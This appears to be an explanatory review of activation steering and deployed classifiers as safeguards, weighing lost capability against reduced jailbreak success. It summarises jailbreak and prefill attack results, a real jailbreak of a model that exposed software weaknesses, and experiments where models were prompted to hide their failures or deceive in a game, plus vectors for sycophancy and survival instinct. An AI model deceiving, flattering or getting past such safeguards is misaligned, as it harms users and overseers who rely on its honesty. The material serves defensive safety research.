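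This is probably because jailbreaks disguise harmful requests as harmless ones. When Goyal and Daumé plotted hidden states from Qwen 2.5 7B, jailbroken harmful requests lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will then affect both kinds. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it illustrates this explanation but doesn't prove it.

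Steering against hallucination had a similar weakness. Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised accuracy on questions with such texts from 35% to between 52% and 57%, and accuracy without any text stayed about the same. When the text was related but irrelevant, such as a sentence about the 1996 college basketball championship for a question about 1994, the unsteered model answered 46% of questions correctly and the steered models 21% to 25%.

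## Can the loss be avoided?

Researchers can avoid much of the capability loss from steering, but they usually have to give up some control or add a component that can make its own mistakes. They have trained models to tolerate steering, applied it only to suspicious requests or certain tokens, and altered the steering vectors. Some of these methods nearly eliminate the loss from gentle steering, but the loss from strong steering has been harder to remove.

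### Training a model to tolerate steering

Ordinary training never exposes a model to steered hidden states, so Stickland and colleagues gave their model practice. Their method, KL-then-steer, disturbs the model with random vectors while it processes ordinary requests, and trains it to respond as the original model would without them. It minimises

loss = average of KL(trained model with steering ‖ original model without steering)

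KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P × ln(P / Q)

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 10%. If steering changes these to 50% each, the divergence is 0.51. If training brings the steered probabilities back to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04. It is zero when the steered and original probabilities are identical.

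Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a concept at random, such as crime or anger.
2. Build a vector from five to ten pairs of sentences, one about that concept and one about something harmless, such as tennis.
3. Multiply the vector by a random positive or negative strength.
4. Add it to the hidden states while the model processes a batch of ordinary requests, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

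The researchers first trained a LoRA add-on on 200,000 requests, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. In about one training step out of eight, they added no vector, which helped the model keep its abilities when it was not being steered. After training, they steered the model with their refusal vector.

A model that learned to ignore vectors everywhere would be impossible to steer. Stickland and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen because the training uses only ordinary requests, and jailbreaks are different enough for the vector to keep its effect. Their results for Llama 2 7B chat support this:

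| Strength k | Model | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| 0 | After KL-then-steer | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| −0.5 | Original | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| −0.5 | After KL-then-steer | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | Original | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| −0.75 | After KL-then-steer | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At k = −0.5, the training reduced the steered model's loss, relative to the original, unsteered model, from 0.48 to 0.10. At k = −0.75, the only strength that did much against prefill attacks, the training left both attack rates unchanged but recovered only 0.50 of the 1.86 points lost.

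The tolerance also carried over to a different kind of vector. When the researchers steered the same trained model against sycophancy at k = −1, it chose the user's suggested answer 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original model steered at the same strength. It also answered more questions correctly (41% compared with 37%) and scored higher on MT-Bench (6.61 compared with 6.45). A developer might therefore need only one training run for several vectors.

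According to the paper's abstract, the best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks while keeping the model almost as helpful as the original, but none of the reported results matches that figure. In the main table, steering with KL-then-steer and no cautious prompt lowers jailbreak success from 20.3% to 13.5% at best, a reduction of a third. A result in the appendix reaches 10.6%, a reduction of 48%, but its MT-Bench score is 6.10. The introduction pairs the 44% with an MT-Bench loss of only 1.5%, but that loss matches the model steered at k = −0.5, whose jailbreak rate fell by just 13%.

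Both of the stronger results also combine KL-then-steer with fine-tuning on refusals, which seems to account for most of the drop in jailbreak success, since it had brought the rate down to 14.3% on its own. With the smaller fine-tuned add-on and light steering, adding KL-then-steer raised jailbreak success from 7.7% to 10.6% and improved the MT-Bench score by only 0.09 points. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning but can't replace it.

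### Steering only suspicious requests

Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it, so a developer can steer the model only on requests that look dangerous. Stickland and colleagues tried two classifiers for detecting these requests. One was a probe that read the model's own hidden state at layer 20. They trained it on 7,500 prompts, half of them harmful, and put both harmful and harmless prompts into jailbreak formats so that the probe couldn't rely on format alone. The other was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, which roughly doubles the memory needed.

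The probe classified 80% of MT-Bench requests as safe, and Llama Guard 2 classified all of them as safe. If steering harms every request equally, the probe should cut the average loss at k = −0.75 from 1.86 points to about 0.37 (0.2 × 1.86). Llama Guard 2 should remove the loss.

The researchers measured the effect only at k = −0.5, where the same reasoning predicts that the probe would cut the loss from 0.48 to about 0.10. That is what they found:

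| Requests steered at k = −0.5 | Jailbreak success, original model | MT-Bench, original model | Jailbreak success, after KL-then-steer | MT-Bench, after KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 6.53 | 20.4% | 6.63 |
| All | 19.3% | 6.05 | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| Those the probe flags | 19.6% | 6.43 | 19.6% | 6.59 |
| Those Llama Guard 2 flags | 20.0% | 6.53 | 19.2% | 6.63 |

The classifiers also removed much of the safety gain. On the jailbreak test, the probe flagged 67% of requests and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%. Some of the rest were not clearly harmful, such as requests for fiction about a crime, but others were attacks that the classifiers missed. In the model trained with KL-then-steer, steering every request lowered jailbreak success by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points with the probe and 1.2 with Llama Guard 2. Stickland and colleagues describe the models with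 classifiers as "slightly less robust". The difference is small in percentage points, but it is more than half of the original reduction.

The average loss also does not show which users are affected. With the probe, one ordinary request in five still gets the vector at full strength, and at k = −0.75 the answers to those requests would be as poor as without the probe. People who often write about crime or medicine might have this problem repeatedly, while other users would never notice it.

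The researchers probed layer 20 because probes at lower layers were bad at recognising MT-Bench requests as safe, but their refusal vector acts from layer 2 onwards. In the experiment, they used the unsteered model's answer whenever a classifier judged the request safe. A real system would have to process a suspicious prompt twice or start steering late, and late steering might work less well.

Three months later, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built the decision into the steering formula:

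h′ = h + f·k·v

The switch f is either 1 or 0. The method sets f using a second vector, the condition vector c, which represents a type of request. It projects the hidden state onto c, keeping only the part that lies along c, and measures the cosine similarity between this part and the whole state. If the similarity is above a threshold, f is 1.

Suppose c is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.7. The state (4, 3) has the projection (4, 0) and a similarity of 0.8, so the model gets the refusal vector. The state (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6, so it doesn't. (The real method also applies a function that compresses large values in the projection.)

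Lee and colleagues built a condition vector for harmful requests from 4,050 machine-written examples in 45 categories, each paired with a harmless instruction. An automatic search then chose the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it. Developers can combine conditions to make rules such as "refuse if the request is about hate speech or adult content", or reverse one so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions.

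One example uses a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. With the refusal vector always on, the model refused to name two countries that use the euro. When the vector was applied only if a condition was met, the model answered, although it listed the European Union as the first country. Conditional steering can stop a vector from interfering with an answer, but the answer will be no better than the unsteered model's.

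A switch applies the full vector to any request above the threshold, however slightly, and gives no protection against one just below it. Once the condition is met, the vector stays on for the rest of the answer, so a single false alarm can spoil all of it.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, criticise such hand-set thresholds as lacking a theoretical basis and replace the switch with a matrix Δ:

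h′ = h + k·Δh

They want Δh to be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. Suppose hidden states hold three numbers, and the third is always zero for harmless requests, as in (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). A harmful request produces (2, 1, 1). If Δ multiplies the refusal vector by the third number and ignores the other two, it leaves the harmless states unchanged and adds the refusal vector to the harmful one.

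Sheng and colleagues collect hidden states from many harmless prompts and look for the directions these states don't use, called their null space. They then fit a matrix that responds only to those directions and whose output for known harmful prompts is as close as possible to the refusal vector. They report that the model refuses more jailbreaks than with earlier steering methods and largely keeps its general capabilities.

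The mathematics guarantees this protection only for harmless requests that resemble the sample. An unusual but harmless request may use a direction that no sampled request did, and the matrix will then steer it. More dangerously, a jailbreak that produces hidden states just like those of harmless requests would get no steering at all. In Goyal and Daumé's plot of a Qwen model, disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones, which hints that this could happen.

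### Steering only the tokens that need it

A developer can also decide token by token whether to steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* gave models system prompts telling them to hide their own failures or to be dismissive towards distressed users, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

They measured each token's position ρ along the steering direction and trained a classifier to find the boundary m between good and bad examples. Tokens above the boundary stay as they are. For tokens below it, they compared two corrections:

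target method: h′ = h + (s − ρ)·u

mirror method: h′ = h + 2k·(m − ρ)·u

Here u is the steering direction, scaled to length 1. The target method moves every token below the boundary to the same position s. With k = 1, the mirror method moves each of these tokens as far above the boundary as it was below.

The two methods differ most near the boundary. Suppose m is 2 and s is 6. Both methods move a clearly dishonest token at −2 by 8. The target method moves a neutral token at 1.9 by 4.1, while the mirror method moves it by only 0.2.

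The table compares both methods with a vector added equally to every token, using Llama 3.3 70B. Judges scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. Without the bad system prompt, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Same vector for every token | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
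| Target method | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror method | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The abstract says that both selective methods preserve capabilities better than uniform steering, but the target method did worse on MMLU when steering for honesty. This is the method that needlessly corrected neutral text, and it moved those tokens a long way because the researchers had set the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest example. (They calculated this from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens.)

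The mirror method avoided most of the damage, partly by steering less. It raised honesty by 38 points, compared with 53 for the target method. Its result for compassion is more impressive, since it gave up only a few points of control and lost almost nothing on MMLU.

The target method's problem did not recur in Qwen3.6 27B, where honesty steering changed the model's MMLU score by at most about 0.6 points. A developer could test for the problem in advance by checking which side of the boundary ordinary text falls on.

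Steering only the answer tokens is simpler but lost much of the control. Honesty reached 38 instead of 75 with the uniform vector, and 42 instead of 77 with the target method. This makes sense if steering works partly by weakening the bad instructions as the model reads them.

The researchers also tested a behaviour they had not used to develop the methods. They told Llama to be abusive, then steered it away from toxicity. All three methods removed most of the abuse. A judge then compared answers to general requests with and without steering, where a 50% win rate for the steered answers would mean no loss. Across the strengths tested, answers steered with the target method won 44% to 51% of comparisons, and those steered with the mirror method won 49% to 53%. Uniformly steered answers won 37% at the lowest strength and 6% at strength 3, the setting that had removed the abuse. This is strong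 evidence for selective steering because it comes from open-ended answers, where damage is easiest to see.

Long conversations showed a similar difference. Uniform steering towards compassion raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while the share stayed stable with the mirror method. Checking every token did not measurably slow the model down.

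Hidden capability losses can also distort tests of the intended behaviour. In a version of the game Among Us, two models play impostors who have to deceive the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers attribute the increase to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduces capability. But steering the same model for honesty with the target method had lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors may have lost some games because they played badly.

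### Changing the vector

If only part of a steering vector causes the loss, removing that part should help on every input, so there is no need to decide when to steer. SKOP and COAST take this approach, and RECT does something similar for weight changes by discarding the relatively small ones.

A developer can also train a vector instead of averaging hidden states. In *YaPO*, Gemma 2 2B answered open-ended questions about everyday life in Portuguese-speaking countries, and a judge scored how well its answers matched reference answers. The unsteered model averaged 5.49 out of 10. An averaged vector cut this to 2.60, while two kinds of trained vector raised it to 5.62 and 5.87. Averaging SAE features instead of hidden states gave 5.45, so training was not the only way to avoid the large drop.

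These open-ended scores measure cultural knowledge rather than general capability, but they are more informative than the paper's MMLU results, which barely changed with any method. On multiple-choice questions about culture, the trained vectors still worked at strengths of 1.5 or 2, whereas accuracy with averaged vectors often collapsed above 0.5.

Vectors can damage safety as well as capability. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, vectors that had nothing to do with refusal made models easier to jailbreak, and removing their overlap with the refusal direction helped only partly. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove. They call their method CAST, the same abbreviation that Lee and colleagues use for conditional steering. It changes the vector v to

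v′ = v − (r·v)·r

where r is a direction of length 1, and then stretches the result to v's original length. If v is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), subtraction leaves (3, 0), and stretching gives (5, 0).

To find r, they compare the steered and unsteered models on harmful prompts and look at the probabilities of words that signal a refusal, such as "cannot". The method searches for the r that best preserves those probabilities, under two limits. The new vector must have nearly the same effect on the intended behaviour as the old one, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The optimiser minimises

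safety loss + λ₁·(change in effect − allowed change) + λ₂·(added false refusals)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise while the vector violates the corresponding limit and fall when it is strictly within that limit. Finding r takes about 90 minutes on one graphics processor for a 7B or 8B model.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness against plain harmful requests and six types of jailbreak, three of which they had not used in training. These are the average attack success rates:

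| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Without the usual refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. Refusals on XSTest's safe prompts were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. The two limits were essential to keeping these refusals low. When Li and Kasneci dropped both in one experiment, the model resisted attacks slightly better, but its refusal rate on the harmless requests rose by 50 points.

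The new vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it in the other two, to 105% and 113%. The researchers suggest that the harmful part of a vector partly counteracts the useful part. A simpler explanation is that stretching lengthens whatever remains of the vector, as in the example above, where the first number grows from 3 to 5.

Some of the safety loss remained in the hardest cases. Li and Kasneci report that the attack success rate never rose more than five points above the unsteered rate, but this figure is an average over the three behaviours. When they steered Llama towards corrigibility at strength 1.5, one type of jailbreak still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, down from 47 points with the original vector.

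The correction also has to be learned separately for each vector. The researchers averaged the directions they had learned for the three behaviours and removed this average from a sycophancy vector, which then raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. When they instead removed a direction learned for that vector, attack success fell to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

The correction did almost nothing to preserve general capability. At strength 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 81.9% by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. The damage to arithmetic seems to come mostly from outside the direction that weakens the model's refusals, so a developer who wants to protect both arithmetic and refusals would need a second correction.

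## How should lost capability be weighed against gained reliability?

Most ways of reducing capability loss don't eliminate it, so a developer still has to decide how much to accept. Researchers have used three rules for this: pick a point on the Pareto frontier, keep the strength of the intervention within a range that seems safe, or set the largest acceptable loss in advance. All three require the developer to judge how bad a successful attack is compared with a worse answer to a harmless question.

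### Frontiers and safe ranges

Stickland and colleagues looked for options on the Pareto frontier, which is a good way to eliminate bad options but not to choose among the rest. If we leave out the settings with classifiers, eight of their options are on the frontier for jailbreak success and MT-Bench. All eight involve extra training, and none is the original model with steering or a cautious prompt. They range from a model that scores 6.63 on MT-Bench, with 20.4% of jailbreaks succeeding, to one that scores 6.01, with 7.7% succeeding.

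The frontier is also less exact than it looks. Some neighbouring options differ by only 0.01 points on MT-Bench, so a second run could easily change which options are on it. Adding measures usually puts more options on the frontier, because an option drops off only when a single other option matches or beats it on every measure.

A safe range of steering strengths, such as the "sweet spot" that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, may not carry over to another model. *Steering Under Compression* steered four models towards longer or shorter reasoning and recorded how often their answers failed by never ending, coming out empty or getting stuck in repetition. Qwen2.5 7B had almost no failures at strengths from −40 to 40, and Gemma 2 9B had almost none from −200 to 200. For Llama 3.1 8B the range was about −6 to 8, and for Mistral 7B it was −4 to 4.

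Much of the difference comes from the length of the hidden states, which averaged 267 in Qwen and 403 in Gemma but about 10 in the other two. The ranges still differ after dividing by these lengths, with an upper limit of 15% of a typical hidden state's length in Qwen and 85% in Llama.

Steering can also fail abruptly just beyond its safe range. When the researchers steered models towards shorter reasoning, the models shortened it by 12% to 30% at most, and with slightly stronger steering they wrote nothing. This failure is hard to predict from the average length of completed answers, so the researchers recommend monitoring the failure rate.

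### A fixed loss budget

A developer can instead set the largest acceptable loss first and then steer as strongly as that allows. Raj tested this rule with CAA vectors in four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). The tests covered seven behaviours, which were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards and cooperation with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour in both directions in every model, for a total of 56 cases.

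For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the most effect, without looking at capability. Among strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, the rule then picks the one with the largest behavioural gain for which

L ≥ −budget on every protected test

Here L is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. The protected tests were MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions), and the budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Suppose steering lowers a model's MMLU score by one point, with an interval from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5. That steering strength passes a budget of three points but fails a budget of one. If every steering strength fails, the model stays unsteered.

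Raj then tested each setting, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed if its behavioural gain was still clearly above zero and its capability loss was still within the same limit.

| Budget | Cases steered, out of 56 | Gain confirmed | Capability confirmed | Both confirmed | Survival among steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 | 72.7% |
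| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates exclude cases where the rule selected no steering. Across all 56 cases, the number of confirmed settings rose from 9 to 40 and then to 43, so nearly all the benefit of loosening the budget came from raising it from one point to three. A looser budget also makes the second test easier to pass, so the higher survival rates don't show that stronger settings are more dependable.

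Some settings may have failed the one-point budget because of noise. Suppose a vector changes 100 of 1,500 MMLU answers, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The score stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is more than one point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges this problem. Enforcing such a tight budget requires many more questions.

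Gains in behaviour carried over to new questions more reliably than limits on capability loss. On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions Raj used to choose the settings and by 12.4 on new ones, but many settings exceeded their capability-loss limit on the new questions. This could be because the rule favours the strongest setting that passes, which is often close to the limit and may have passed partly by luck. With a three-point limit, 12 of 14 settings stayed within it on new questions in Qwen, compared with 8 of 14 in Mistral.

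A budget limits losses only in the abilities it tests. The three-point settings lowered GSM8K accuracy by about ten points on average and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. A developer who needs a model to do arithmetic should therefore include a test of written arithmetic in the budget.

The benefit can also disappear outside the test, even when a setting stays within its budget. Raj gave the steered models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4. Sycophancy responded as intended, with the average score falling from 2.29 to 1.35 when steered down and rising to 2.77 when steered up. But steering towards refusal lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering hallucination in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

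### Comparing methods at equal effect

A loss budget limits how much capability one method may remove. To compare two methods, a developer should also measure their losses at the same gain in reliability. Suppose that at strength 1, vector A raises refusals of harmful requests by 20 points and lowers a model's GSM8K score by 4, while vector B raises refusals by 10 points and lowers the score by 2. If doubling the strength doubles the gain in refusals and quadruples the loss on GSM8K, B needs strength 2 to match A's 20-point gain, and it then lowers the score by 8 points, twice as much as A.

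*Steering Under Compression* used such a comparison to find out whether steering costs more in a compressed model, meaning one whose weights a developer has rounded to save memory. For each version of a model, the researchers found the strength that produced a chosen effect, usually half of the largest effect in the uncompressed model. They then calculated

cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at that strength

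Steering three uncompressed models towards a more positive or negative tone lowered their GSM8K scores by two to five points. With weights rounded to eight bits, the drop was one point smaller, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. That interval is within the three-point margin the researchers had set in advance for calling the drops equivalent. With four bits, the interval ran from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 points larger, which is too wide to show whether the drops were equivalent.

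The measured loss of capability depended heavily on the benchmark. The researchers steered only the last token at each step and had planned to use MMLU, but its score stayed flat at every steering strength. When they steered all the tokens instead, the score fell from 80% to 36%. With their original setup, they would have concluded that even very strong steering did not reduce capability. They therefore switched to GSM8K, where the vector acts on every new token as the model works through the problem.

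The software that reads the answers can also affect the result. The researchers found that their software had missed some correct final numbers, and fixing it changed the scores of 1,644 answers. Before the fix, one set of Llama results had seemed to show too large a loss of capability to include in the comparison.

An equal-effect comparison can also hide a loss that occurs before any steering. Rounding Mistral's weights to four bits lowered its GSM8K score from 54.5% to 36.5%, a far larger drop than steering caused. The loss from steering appeared to be eight points smaller in the compressed Mistral than in the original. The researchers attribute this partly to the compressed model having less capability left to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original lost at most five points. A difference of eight therefore implies that steering slightly improved the compressed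 model. Developers should report the unsteered score alongside the loss from steering.

The method broke down when the researchers steered the length of the reasoning, because the largest change in length came when models stopped producing usable answers. Steering strong enough to produce half that change already brought the models close to collapse. Where at least 30% of answers failed at a neighbouring steering strength, the average measured capability loss was 53 points, compared with 8 points where fewer than 5% failed. The remedy was to exclude strengths with more than 10% failures before choosing the effect to match.

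### A break-even calculation

To choose between confirmed settings, a developer has to compare different kinds of harm. The calculation below illustrates this comparison using Stickland and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B chat at k = −0.75, where steering lowered jailbreak success by 2.7 percentage points and the MT-Bench score by 1.86 points. It doesn't estimate the harm from any real product.

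Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are attacks, and the developer steers all of them:

- Successful attacks prevented: 100 × 0.027 = 2.7
- Quality lost on harmless requests: 9,900 × 1.86 = 18,414 points
- Points lost per attack prevented: 18,414 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 6,800

Steering is worthwhile for the developer if one successful attack does more harm than making about 6,800 harmless answers one point worse each.

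The team's probe flagged 67% of the requests in the jailbreak test and 20% of the harmless MT-Bench questions. If the developer steers only flagged requests, steering prevents 1.8 successful attacks and costs 3,683 points, which gives a break-even figure of about 2,000. In general,

break-even = (1 − p)·f·c / (p·d·s)

Here p is the share of requests that are attacks, f is the share of harmless requests the developer steers, and c is the number of points lost on each. On the other side, d is the share of attacks the developer steers, and s is the fall in their success rate. The answer depends heavily on these numbers:

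| Assumptions | Points lost per attack prevented |
|---|---|
| Steer everything, 1% of requests are attacks | 6,800 |
| Steer only what the probe flags | 2,000 |
| Steer everything, 0.1% are attacks | 69,000 |
| Steer everything, 10% are attacks | 620 |
| Steer everything, 1% are attacks and all of them are prefill attacks | 1,000 |
| Fine-tune to refuse harmful requests instead of steering, 1% are attacks | 165 |

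The rarer attacks are, the more capability harmless users lose for each attack prevented. The kind of attack also matters, because steering was much more effective against prefill attacks. For ordinary jailbreaks, fine-tuning reduces capability far less than any steering option, although its loss of 0.10 points on MT-Bench is so small that it could be noise.

The figure of 2,000 assumes that steering works equally well on the attacks the probe catches and those it misses. This was roughly true of the original model at k = −0.5, but in the model trained to tolerate steering, the probe preserved only 0.8 of the 2.7 points of protection. If the same happened at k = −0.75, the break-even figure would be about 4,600.

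Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the remaining attacks. If the probe flagged 1% of harmless requests instead of 20%, the break-even figure would fall from 2,000 to about 100. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, which would bring the figure to zero. But there were only 80 questions, so its actual false-alarm rate could be close to 4%, which would put the figure at around 400.

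The calculation also treats all successful attacks as equally harmful and all lost points as equally important, though a slightly duller poem matters less than a mistake in medical advice. Some attacks may count as prevented only because steering turned the answers into gibberish. The benchmark questions and jailbreaks aren't a sample of real traffic, and the calculation omits the extra computation.

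The calculation also counts attempts, but the number of successful attackers may matter more. If attempts were independent, steering would barely hinder a persistent attacker, since someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 90% of the time without it and 86% of the time with it.

### What deployed safeguards cost

Anthropic has published figures for several safeguards in its own products. Most of these safeguards are classifiers that check a conversation and can block an answer without changing the main model's weights or hidden states. Their main drawbacks are extra refusals, replacement answers from a weaker model, and added computation.

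In February 2025, Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It also reported that the classifiers required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant.

If 1% of requests were attacks and these results held in practice, the classifiers would prevent about 82 successful attacks in every 10,000 requests and cause about 38 extra refusals. Even if only one request in 10,000 were an attack, they would cause about 47 extra refusals for each attack prevented. This is clearly a much better trade-off than steering Llama 2, although refusals and MT-Bench points are different units, because the classifiers stop most attacks and leave nearly all harmless requests alone. But real attackers can adapt, so the benefit in practice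 may be smaller.

The next version needed even less extra computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. A probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The United Nations University says in an explainer that about 5.5% of exchanges go to this second stage.

The developers also had to make trade-offs between versions. In figures that OwnYourAI, a vendor, reproduces from the paper, the final design refused 0.050% of traffic, up from 0.036% for an earlier two-stage design, but it used about an eighth as much computation, and testers found serious weaknesses less often. Its discovery rate was 0.00505. If the unit is a thousand attempts, that is one weakness per 198,000 attempts or so, and the apparent gain in security may rest on very few events.

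Anthropic accepted a much larger loss of capability with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When the model's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, the company said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes affect harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier refusal rates.

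Many of the false alarms are deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In another post, Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as finding weaknesses that other tools can already find.

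Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a revised classifier cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The drop was largest for everyday health questions, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Here too, the apparent loss of capability depends on the benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, when the testing company Vals AI counted its refusals as failures instead of letting a weaker model answer. But its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards would hardly matter to most users, but a scientist could find the model much less useful.

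The successor, Fable 5.1, allows a more direct comparison, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a second version, Mythos 5.1, with identical weights and looser safeguards for approved users. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The stricter safeguards therefore lowered the score by about five points. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, although the company had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

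Monitoring affects ordinary users less than blocking does. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation just after answering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the most serious ones. The check adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. Because it runs after the answer, it helps the company find misuse but doesn't prevent the first harmful reply.

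### Is the cost worth accepting?

The main argument for accepting less capability is that some attacks could do extreme harm. Anthropic blocked most biology requests because it feared catastrophic misuse, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. A loss such as 6,800 slightly worse answers seems small compared with the harm a biological weapon could do.

This argument supports only safeguards that make such an attack less likely. With Llama 2 steered at k = −0.75, an attacker would need about six attempts on average instead of five. That does little to prevent a catastrophe, however severe. Stickland and colleagues say their method isn't suitable where avoiding failure is crucial.

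A safeguard that reduces a model's capability may also allow an earlier release. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. If Anthropic could not have released the model without safeguards, the fair comparison is with no new model at all, and even a frustrating version is better than that for most users.

The people who lose help are sometimes working to prevent harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to stop. Security staff likewise need to find weaknesses before attackers do.

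A safeguard may also prevent less harm than it seems to, because attackers have other tools. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software weaknesses and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding.

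The jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and the company suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. A developer may therefore accept extra refusals to avoid losing a product altogether, even when the attack itself would do little harm.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has five levels, each several times more serious than the one below, and takes account of what attackers could already do. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have rated highly in December 2021, before any tool could find it, but would rate zero now that every scanner can. On such a scale, preventing one critical jailbreak can be worth more than preventing dozens of minor ones, a difference that an average attack success rate doesn't reflect.

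Safeguards can also drive users away. Anthropic acknowledges that many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. If these users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the developer loses customers and nobody is safer. Sending flagged requests to a less capable model reduces this risk. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calls this far better for the user than a refusal, though Interconnects adds that the filters can still be frustrating.

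Users can't weigh lost capability against gained reliability if the developer hides the loss. Fable 5 originally had safeguards that covertly reduced its usefulness for developing other language models. The news site LeoDex reports that the methods included steering vectors and changes to prompts and parameters. Researchers couldn't tell whether a poor result came from their own work or from the safeguards. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that some accused the company of "secret sabotage".

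In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false alarms because users can't easily probe them. It called using them "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced them with visible safeguards, which were likely to flag more harmless requests.
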